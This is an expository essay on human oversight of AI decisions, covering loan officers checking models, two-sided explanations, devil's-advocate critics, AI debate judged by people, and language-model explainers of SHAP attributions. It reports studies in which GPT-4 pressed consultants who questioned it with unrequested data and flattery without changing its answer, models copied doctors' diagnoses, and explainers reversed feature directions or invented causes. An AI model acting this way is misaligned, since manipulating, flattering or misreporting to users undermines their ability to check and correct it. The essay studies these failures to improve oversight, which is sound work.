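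According to other models, some officers might check far more often than others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, find that tiny differences in people's ability to verify AI output can lead to very different behaviour. In the example above, an officer who values the effort at $4.90 checks every file, while a colleague who values it at $5.10 checks none. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' effort is also affected when they misjudge the system's capability. If the system is right 95% of the time, a $100 bonus is just enough to make checking worthwhile. But an officer who thinks it is right 99% of the time expects to gain an average of only $1 per check, so she stops checking.

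Wharton's summary also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses. If the bank knew that most errors involved self-employed applicants, it could pay officers to check those files closely and leave most of the others alone. An overseer who can't tell where the errors are has to choose between trusting the system and redoing all the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) traces this trade-off to older research on automation.

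### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

An officer who wants to check a recommendation may start by asking the model about it. Randazzo and colleagues studied such conversations in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which they also presented in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in February 2026. They analysed exchanges between GPT-4 and consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who had to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

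Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports a sample of 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. When consultants first questioned its advice, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but didn't change the conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own judgement. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh's figure of 72 probably counts only those who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

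The study is better evidence about what GPT-4 wrote than about its effect on decisions. Walsh's article doesn't report how often consultants gave in, or how often they would have changed their minds without the extra arguments. Downes, a critic of the study, points out that it used OpenAI's 2023 model and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of what the researchers call persuasion may have been a reasonable defence of a reasonable choice. One co-author's conclusion that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised" goes well beyond this evidence.

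In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and sometimes copied the doctors' own diagnoses. A model may be wrong whether it defends its own answer or agrees with the person, so neither behaviour gives the person an independent check.

Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, which avoids both problems. They also suggest having a separate model criticise the first one's output. Their third suggestion is to ask the model for neutral, academic wording, but this may not help much, since only neutral explanations clearly increased reliance in Marusich and colleagues' experiment.

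### People who overrule a better system

So far the worry has been that people accept too much. They can also do harm by rejecting good advice. A person corrects some of the system's errors and introduces new ones, and she improves on the system alone only if she corrects more than she introduces:

(1 − p)·(1 − b) > p·(1 − a)

When a system is right 80% of the time, a person who makes the final decision will be more accurate than the system only if she is more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. She must be more than 19 times as likely when the system is right 95% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is right 99% of the time. The loan officers in the earlier example were only twice as likely to reject a wrong recommendation, so their accuracy was lower than the system's, at 72% compared with 80%.

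Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results.

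Most of those experiments predate current language models, so their averages are weak evidence about any particular system today. The pattern may still hold, because it depends on people's ability to tell when the system is right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone also scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it.

*Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies the hypothesis that people rely too much on what would be easy or hard for a person when they predict how well an AI will do. If a colleague couldn't count the letter "r" in "strawberry", we would doubt their ability at harder tasks, but a language model that makes this mistake may still do better than people at tasks they find difficult. A loan officer who sees the system make one simple error could start to overrule it on applications where it is more accurate than she is.

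Whether a doctor and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone also matters for policy. A hospital that would otherwise have no AI gains from a doctor who uses it imperfectly. If the hospital could realistically use the AI alone instead, the same doctor may lower accuracy, and the hospital needs another reason to leave the final decision to her.

### What the person can add

The best accuracy-related reason to leave the final decision to a person is that the person may have local knowledge. A loan officer may learn on the phone that the applicant's employer is about to close, and the system won't have this information unless someone enters it in the file. If she overrules the system only when she has such information, she can reject wrong recommendations many times as often as right ones. Experiments probably understate this benefit. Marusich and colleagues' participants judged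 incomes and students' results from the same kind of information that GPT-4o had, and the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial had a written case but no patient to examine.

Someone who disputes a decision needs a person who can reverse it, but that person doesn't have to approve every decision. A bank could let the system decide routine applications and send appeals to an officer, who could then focus on cases where someone already suspects a mistake. This would miss errors in the applicant's favour, because applicants don't appeal when they get the loan they wanted. If an employer used the same arrangement for dismissals, the review would come too late for a worker who had already lost her job.

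An appeal also depends on what information the person can get. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of California's dismissal law would have entitled workers to a copy of their own data from the past 12 months, but the final law gives them a right only to a description of it. A driver who believes the software miscounted her deliveries may need the records themselves to prove it. The earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, whereas the final one leaves enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors.

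Accountability is harder to weigh. A named officer gives an applicant someone to question and the bank someone to discipline. But if the bank gives her two minutes per file and no reason to check, she takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching, while the managers who chose the system and set the pace avoid it. The bank could instead make those managers answer for the system's error rate, which wouldn't require an officer to approve each decision.

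This kind of accountability also leads to more wrong decisions when the officer is less accurate than the system. In the loan example, keeping her in charge adds eight per hundred files. Some of the applicants she turns down could then hold her responsible for a refusal that the system alone would not have made.

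## Presenting arguments on several sides

A person who questions a model may get only more arguments for its answer, as the consultants did with GPT-4. A system can present opposing arguments without being asked, as Ajwani and colleagues recommend. If the system argues for several answers, one argument may include a fact that another leaves out.

### Four formats for one loan file

Suppose the decision model has marked a loan application as high risk. The simplest two-sided explanation gives reasons for and against that answer. Another format argues separately for each possible answer, such as one paragraph for high risk and one for low risk. An explanation about a mole might have three paragraphs, one each for melanoma, carcinoma and sun damage.

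A devil's advocate argues only against the recommendation, and its argument usually appears alongside an ordinary explanation. In a group, it may argue against whatever most members favour. In a debate, two copies of a language model defend opposing answers over several rounds, so the copy arguing for low risk can reply to the copy arguing for high risk.

All four formats can consist entirely of black-box explanations, because a model needs only a question and an answer to generate an argument. Some designs give the model more information. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a system that searches the biomedical literature for evidence supporting and opposing an AI's suggestion.

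In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant built on a small Llama model generates ten answers to a question, with reasons for each. It can show a counter-explanation only if at least one of these attempts reached a different answer, because it uses the reasoning from that attempt. It gives counter-explanations to users who trust it a lot and supporting explanations to users who trust it little.

### Choices that affect the reader

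A designer can ask the model for both cases in one request or in separate ones. With a single request, the model may write a strong case for one side and a weak one for the other. Separate requests make this less likely, but the two cases may then contradict each other about the facts.

Readers may also take a longer case for a stronger one, or give too much weight to the one they read first or last. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, limited debaters to 100 words a turn. The debaters wrote at the same time and saw only the previous rounds, because earlier research suggested that judges favour a speaker who can respond to the other within the round. The researchers also made a second version of each debate with the arguments in the opposite order.

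Whether to show the system's own answer is a bigger decision. If the loan officer can see "high risk", that answer has probably influenced her before she reads the two arguments. If she can't see it, the format resembles Prudence's approach, and she has to work out for herself which argument is better.

The designer must also decide whether to let a side concede. Carro and colleagues required their debaters to stick to their positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise give the same answer in different words. That rule makes sense for studying debate, but a loan officer would find it useful to know that a model can find no argument for "low risk".

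### Fact-checking with both sides in view

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to try to fool readers. For the two-sided format, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in separate requests to explain why a claim was true and why it was false. They showed the two explanations side by side without a verdict. ChatGPT's ordinary, one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly when that one-sided verdict was right and when it was wrong.

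| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

The two-sided explanation raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right, compared with the one-sided explanation. Both differences are statistically significant. If they held in other settings, adding a second side would improve overall accuracy only when the system was right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so people's overall accuracy was lower with the two-sided explanation (roughly 69%) than with the one-sided one (74%).

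The two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia paragraphs either. People given the paragraphs were right 73% of the time but took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people given one-sided explanations.

The two-sided format in the experiment added an opposing case and removed ChatGPT's verdict. Some of the reduction in overreliance may therefore have come from hiding the verdict, as in the experiments on withholding recommendations. A group that saw both cases and the verdict would have helped separate the two effects.

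People's comments show that in 41.8% of cases they chose the side whose argument seemed stronger. This works only if the model produces stronger arguments for the true side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. He ranks fifth, and the argument against the claim included this. Some readers still believed the argument for the claim, which only asserted that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia.

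In another 26.9% of cases, the two paragraphs supported the same answer, and people adopted it. ChatGPT sometimes called a claim true even when the researchers had asked it to explain why the claim was false, which helped readers. This benefit may shrink with models that are better at arguing for any position they are assigned, and the models in Ajwani and colleagues' experiment already did so readily.

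### Exam answers with arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer visible in an experiment with eight hard exam problems. One group of 25 people saw the answer with arguments for and against it. Another group saw the full reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answers, and another saw a summary of the trace.

| Format | Correct answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were wrong |
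|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |

People accepted wrong advice least often when they read two-sided explanations, and they still accepted more correct answers than people who saw the answer alone. A safeguard should have both effects. Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that this was the only format that genuinely improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

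The paper's own figures don't support its claim that only two-sided explanations helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because reasoning traces did too. The traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points over the answer alone and left acceptance of wrong answers practically unchanged. They also tied with two-sided explanations for the best accuracy.

The last column, which the researchers call false trust, raises another problem. They write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest for the answer alone, so every kind of explanation in the experiment reduced it. They acknowledge this in a footnote and reasonably suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject couldn't judge a bare answer.

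None of these differences is reliable, because the groups are so small. The 11-point gap in *b* between one-sided and two-sided explanations has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the 1-point gap in false trust between two-sided explanations and traces is not evidence of a real difference.

The results also varied with what people said they knew. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. Two-sided explanations did best in the middle group, with 64.0% accuracy compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the solution, two-sided explanations did worst, with 61.5% compared with 80.0%. An argument against a correct answer could make someone who had rightly accepted it doubt it. However, few judgements fell into this group, so the difference may be due to chance.

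Readers of two-sided explanations could tell better than readers of reasoning traces when the text was helping them. They were right 64.0% of the time when they rated the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. Readers of reasoning traces were right less often when they rated the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%). When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half the answers were wrong. A company that chose between formats by asking users what they found helpful could therefore choose the worse one.

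### Radiologists and lists of diagnoses

A larger experiment with doctors seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in their diagnosis. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief diagnosis, a list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

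| Advice | Average length | Advice correct | Gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 63 words | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% (first item) | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 189 words | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with either correct or incorrect explanations. For the list, the ranges refer to its first item.

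Only the step-by-step format did clearly better than no AI, and it beat the list by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasons let doctors check the logic, while a list of five names makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. They cite older research in which people shown a longer list of possible causes were more likely to think it complete.

A simpler explanation is that the groups received advice of different accuracy. GPT-4's answers varied with the format, and the groups' gains follow the same order as the accuracy of their advice. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven of 20 cases for radiologists given the list, compared with four for those given step-by-step reasons. The list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, but radiologists who trusted its first item had worse advice than the step-by-step group.

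The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. But the advantage disappeared when they compared only cases in which all formats were right or all were wrong. Accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 77.6% without AI. This second comparison drops the cases that made the original one unfair, but the researchers point out that it also drops those where the advice could have made the most difference.

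The finding that doctors often followed the list's first item when it was wrong has the same weakness. The list's seven mistakes were not the same set as the four in the step-by-step format, and some may have been more tempting.

The list was also a poor test of arguing for several answers. For a woman with a mass in one eye and tumours in her liver, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first as the "best fit", then listed four other conditions, mostly with reasons why each was less likely. The patient had melanoma of the eye, which was not on the list. Ajwani and colleagues propose making a case for each answer, which GPT-4 did not do here.

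Spitzer and colleagues also write that the step-by-step reasons helped the radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list. The radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasons, and between 25% and 31% when they saw the brief diagnosis. The reasons gave no visible extra protection against wrong diagnoses, so their advantage over the brief diagnosis probably came mostly from better advice and from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily.

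One-sided explanations can still help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with law school admission questions in which people who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with 62.5% of correct predictions and reached the right answer in 27.5% of the cases where the prediction was wrong. With a language model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. A logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, so an explanation can draw attention to the step that fails. The venture loan's file contained no feature attributions, so a loan officer could not have checked phi-2's paragraph in the same way.

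### Devil's advocates

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model should challenge a decision model's output instead of only turning it into readable prose. The paper suggests prompting the language model to be a "helpful XAI adversary" (explainable AI) and giving it examples of the objections wanted. Its output might include how confident the decision model is, when the explanation could be unreliable, whether two attribution methods rank different features as most important, or whether a slight change to one input would change the decision.

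For the venture loan, such a critic could have said that the score was mainly due to the size of the loan, that the applicant's income had counted in his favour, and that a smaller loan might have passed. Those objections would have helped the officer more than a general warning that models make mistakes. But to make them truthfully, the critic needs the attributions and a way to rerun the score. If it has only the answer, it can invent a plausible weakness as easily as an ordinary explainer can invent a plausible reason.

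When a user disagrees with the model's prediction, one suggested prompt has the critic ask whether the model may have used information the user can't see. This could help someone who is wrongly overruling a good model, but it could also persuade a loan officer to drop a justified objection, much as GPT-4's extra arguments could have worn down the consultants.

Suh and colleagues have not tested the prompts they propose. They are encouraged by an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups found a language-model devil's advocate useful for deciding how far to trust an AI's recommendation. However, the ratings of reasoning traces showed that people's impressions are weak evidence of better decisions.

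An AI critic may also help by changing how a group treats disagreement. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said the AI's objections made them feel less alone in holding a different opinion. Another thought that if the outcome stayed the same, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. The study warns that too many objections could overload people and make the group less willing to use the critic.

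If the decision model is right 95% of the time, a critic that always objects will object to a correct answer 19 times out of 20. Officers may then learn to skip its objections, just as Bo and colleagues suspected people would learn to ignore a repeated reminder. They would have less reason to skip them if the critic objected only when it found a specific, checkable fault.

### Debates with human judges

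Researchers who study debate mostly want to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent is trying to expose it. Their experiments are also relevant to the loan officer, because the judge in them has to choose between two fluent arguments without knowing which is right.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks". In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the participant could question them. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o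 adviser argued for an answer chosen at random.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The difference was clearest among people with mainstream views. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, the 4.7-point advantage of debate could be due to chance. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate, but they were still overconfident.

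The single adviser was wrong about half the time, an error rate few banks would accept. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions in which the adviser defended the correct answer, and in about 37% of those in which it defended the wrong one. From these published figures, we can roughly estimate the effect of a better adviser. If people reacted to it in the same way, judges would match the 70.1% accuracy from debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and would reach about 75% if it was right 80% of the time. They might also learn to trust a more reliable adviser more, which would increase both the benefit of its correct advice and the harm from its mistakes.

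Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total, but only about a fifth judged a debate alone and then answered the question it had covered. That group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

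The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers. If people had learned nothing and guessed again, their accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%. The final gap between debate and the single adviser was about 9 points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size. Rahman and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because both conditions started at about the same level.

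Carro and colleagues also found that people who judged debates were more accurate when they were more confident. In a pooled sample, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for the 28% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. A loan committee whose members read both cases and vote separately might therefore do as well as one that meets to discuss them.

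People who read both sides of a debate are still influenced by how the arguments are worded. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories in which each side accused a different suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon or hidden fallacies, making an early point more prominent, or lengthening the argument with an extra reason. People's verdicts shifted towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. No technique had a significant effect on its own, though the estimate for length was the largest.

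Two features of the design make this figure hard to apply to an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so the texts were more manipulative than average. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent never replied to the new fallacies or jargon. The main argument for debate is that an opponent will point such things out. The experiment therefore shows how judges react to unanswered tricks, which may be fairly common when both debaters are the same model with the same blind spots.

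### Stating the gain and the loss together

On a much smaller scale, a single number can also be presented from two sides. "An 80% chance of repayment" and "a 20% chance of default" give the same information but draw attention to different outcomes. The choice of wording can affect the explainer before the officer reads anything.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven language models 240 invented decisions, such as whether to put $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. They stated the odds as either the chance of success or the chance of failure, and the models could answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for a Qwen model to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Switches between yes and no were rare, at 0.6%. Most often, a model answered uncertain when given the chance of success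 and no when given the chance of failure.

The proposed remedy is to state both probabilities before the model gives advice. For the startup, the text would give a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. In a test with three models and 32 of the 240 decisions, stating both cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves, without changing the wording, reduced it only to 22.8%.

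The remedy's success is less surprising than it looks, because once the researchers had rewritten both versions to state both probabilities, the two versions were the same text. The models should then have disagreed with themselves only as often as when they answer the same question repeatedly, which was 7.1% of the time. The result confirms that the rewriting works when someone does it correctly, but the experiment didn't test whether software can find and convert the probabilities in a customer's rambling email.

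A credit model makes this easier because its output is already a number. Software could always give the explainer both probabilities, such as a 94% chance that the venture loan defaults and a 6% chance that it is repaid. This takes almost no effort and adds one clause to the text. It is a much weaker safeguard than a second argument, since it gives no reasons and leaves the explainer free to select facts. Zhang and colleagues measured whether advice was consistent, not whether it was correct, and they did not test whether people made better decisions with it.

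### What a second side costs

Two arguments of equal length can make a clear decision look like a close one. With a 94% predicted chance of default, approving the venture loan should be hard to justify, but a capable model could still write a good paragraph about the applicant's income and age. Suppose such paragraphs led officers to approve one in five applications with this score. If the score were accurate and the officers picked no better than chance, about 94% of those borrowers would default.

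This false balance differs from selective framing. In the earlier example with five findings, a second paragraph would have restored the two findings in the applicant's favour. But to arrive at 43%, the officer would also have needed the strength of each finding, which two equally confident paragraphs don't give her. Printing the decision model's probability above them would help, but it would effectively show her the recommendation. Making the weaker side shorter would also help, but the explainer would then have to determine which side is weaker, and a mistake could make the explanation one-sided again.

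Reading both sides also takes time. A debate in Carro and colleagues' format could contain at most six turns of 100 words, which would take two or three minutes to read. Tasks in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where judges also wrote questions and waited for replies, took about 11 minutes each. At that rate, a loan officer with 40 files a day would need more than seven hours for the debates alone.

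Presenting both sides can lead people to reject correct advice, depending on what they would otherwise have seen. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people shown both sides judged 14 points worse on claims where a one-sided explanation would have been right. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted correct answers 6 points less often with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones, but 7 points more often than with the answer alone. A bank that already shows officers a fluent one-sided paragraph should therefore expect them to reject more good recommendations if it adds a paragraph arguing the other side, but a bank that shows only a score might not see this loss.

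A bank could limit all three drawbacks by adding the opposing case only to doubtful files. It could look for these by having the model attempt each file ten times, as in *Adjust for Trust*, since different answers to the same question are some evidence that the question is open. But officers would then see no opposing case on files where the model makes the same mistake all ten times.

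## Giving the explainer the decision model's intermediate signals

If the explainer has no information about the reason for a loan score, its arguments for and against the loan can both miss that reason. Ajwani and colleagues therefore recommend giving the explainer as many of the decision model's intermediate signals as possible, so that it can report more than a plausible guess.

### Signals and the access they need

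| Signal | What the developer needs | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | The model's output scores | Describing a close call as a certain one |
| Runner-up answers | The output scores, or several attempts at the same question | Ignoring a strong alternative |
| Feature attributions | Permission to run the model many times on altered inputs | Naming features that hardly mattered |
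| Retrieved passages | A log of the documents the system fetched | Citing a document the model never received |
| Activations | The values inside the model, and usually its weights | Missing an influence that the output doesn't reveal |

A bank that trained its own credit model can collect all the signals the model produces, but one that buys scores from an agency may get only the scores themselves.

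Probabilities are the easiest signal to provide, but they can be wrong too. Pratama and Tseng used their model's probabilities to label each applicant's risk as high, moderate or low, and gave these labels to phi-2. The probabilities had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice the researchers' limit of 0.05. Even a perfectly faithful explainer would have passed this error on to the loan officer.

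### An address change behind the score

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 57% risk of default for one applicant. Its average prediction for all applicants, the baseline, is 30%. Additive attributions divide the difference among the features, so that they add up to the prediction:

0.30 (baseline) + 0.22 (recent address change) + 0.09 (debt ratio) − 0.04 (income) = 0.57

A black-box explainer would probably write about debt and income, because lenders usually worry about those. An explainer that has the attributions can name the address change, and the officer can look into it. She may find that the applicant never moved and the city only renamed the street, which would make the main reason for the score a clerical error. If she had read about debt and income instead, she would have checked the payslips and found nothing wrong.

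SHAP, the most widely used attribution method, measures how much the prediction changes when the model is given each feature, averaged over every order in which the features could be given. Suppose the model predicts 30% with no information about the applicant, 50% with only the address change, 37% with only the debt ratio, and 61% with both. The address change adds 20 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its attribution is 22. The debt ratio adds 7 or 11 points, so its attribution is 9. If income always lowers the prediction by 4 points, the 30% baseline and the three attributions add up to a prediction of 57%.

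An explainer can misinterpret even these exact numbers. It might write that the debt ratio alone raised the risk by 9 points, when on its own the ratio would have raised it by 7. It might also write that correcting the address would lower the prediction by 22 points, when the correction would lower it by 24, to 33%. The attributions describe only the model's behavior, so they give no evidence that moving house makes people default.

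### Checking the prose against the numbers

Suppose the explainer has the attributions and writes: "This application is risky mainly because of the high debt ratio. A modest income adds to the risk. The applicant also moved recently, probably after falling behind on rent." Software can extract these claims and compare them with the attributions.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Does the text name the largest attributions? | Yes, it names all three features |
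| Sign | Does each feature push the risk the way the text claims? | No, income lowered the risk |
| Ranking | Does the text put the features in the right order? | No, the address change mattered most |
| Invented cause | Does every stated cause appear in the explainer's input? | No, the file contains nothing about rent arrears |

Some researchers measure omission by the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that the named features account for. A text that left out the address change would cover 0.13 of 0.35, or 37%. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system that also gives the explainer retrieved text, reports coverage of 94.2% over 30 runs. High coverage suggests that a text omits little, but it doesn't rule out other errors, since the faulty paragraph above has coverage of 100%.

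Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks. The text must name only features on the explainer's list, give each one the right direction, and include the largest. Phi-2's paragraph about the venture loan failed all three, since the applicant's age wasn't on the list. When a text fails, they recommend replacing it with a fixed template. A sentence such as "The address change contributed 22 points to the predicted risk" is dull, but software can fill it in without reversing a sign. With only three features to report, a bank could reasonably use the template from the start.

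The explainer can also revise its text. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, built a system in which one language model writes the text and another extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each feature. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and returns a list of errors, which the first model uses to revise the text. The researchers tested several versions of the system with five language models on five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic version performed best, reducing the number of unfaithful texts by 90% after three rounds.

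Invented causes are harder to catch than wrong signs, because the attributions contain nothing to compare them with. The rank, sign and value checks come from *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), which also tried to score the assumptions a model adds using perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. According to He and Martens, perplexity did not work when the assumptions were part of a full paragraph. Even a good measure of plausibility would probably have passed the remark about rent, which is plausible but has no basis in the file.

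### How often models distort attributions

The audit of phi-2 covered one loan. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured error rates for five newer or larger models. They took 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four datasets, on credit, employment, school performance and law school admission. For each decision, a model received the person's details, the predicted probability, the threshold for an unfavorable decision and the three largest SHAP values, then wrote an explanation addressed to the person. Another language model extracted the claims from the explanations. In a manual check of 100 texts, 94 of its extractions were fully correct.

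| Explainer | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct | Directions correct, credit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

These rates are per feature, but a reader cares whether the whole explanation is right. Each text covers three features, so between 1.4% and 4.2% of Claude's explanations had at least one wrong direction, depending on how many of the errors were in the same texts. For GPT-4o-mini, the range is 29% to 86%.

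Most of the errors would be hard for a reader to spot. In 86% of the cases where the model got a feature's direction wrong, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Several features in the credit data, which came from Germany in the 1970s, had counterintuitive effects. Having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, as did a credit history labeled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these features correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 usually did. Pratama and Tseng suspected that phi-2 had followed general associations about credit over the numbers in its prompt, and the errors in this larger sample fit that explanation.

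Models also invented reasons when the attributions did not seem to support the decision. For a third of the students, the three largest attributions all lowered the predicted risk of failing. The school's hypothetical rule sent anyone with a risk above 10% to remedial classes, so a student could be over the threshold despite mostly favorable features. Mistral's two models often described those features as problems, and told students who had never failed a class about their past "challenges". A designer could make this less likely by having the explainer state the threshold first and giving it the combined effect of the features left off the list.

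The errors affected women more than men. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favor, but GPT-4o-mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model gave the right direction for the most important feature in only 37% of women's cases, compared with 70% of men's. Hiding people's sex and age from the explainer would not solve this, because the error comes from the years of experience. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no such differences in accuracy between groups for Claude or GPT-4.1, which made few of these errors.

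All the decisions in this study were unfavorable, so the explainers dealt only with refusals. They might make fewer or different errors when explaining approvals.

### How the prompt changes the use of attributions

*How Prompting Shapes Decisions* (Schwall, Becker and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) analyzed nearly 300,000 prompts in which a language model made decisions with the help of data from explainable-AI methods. The data hardly influenced the model's decisions, but changes to the prompt influenced them significantly. The researchers conclude that such a model may be more sensitive to presentation than to the reliability of the underlying system.

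Making a decision is a different task from reporting a number, so a model that copies "+0.22" correctly into a paragraph may still fail to use it when asked whether the officer should trust the score. The Karlsruhe result is therefore a stronger warning about explainers that also give advice than about those that only describe attributions.

Prompts also affect descriptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared a short prompt with a longer one that explained SHAP and the task in more detail, and He and Martens report that the longer one consistently did better. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' employment data, GPT-4o-mini replaced an employee's real details with more typical ones in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out attributes such as sex and age, up from 6 when it included them. It told people who had received outside job offers that they had received few. The omission should have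 made no difference, because the decision model had never used those attributes.

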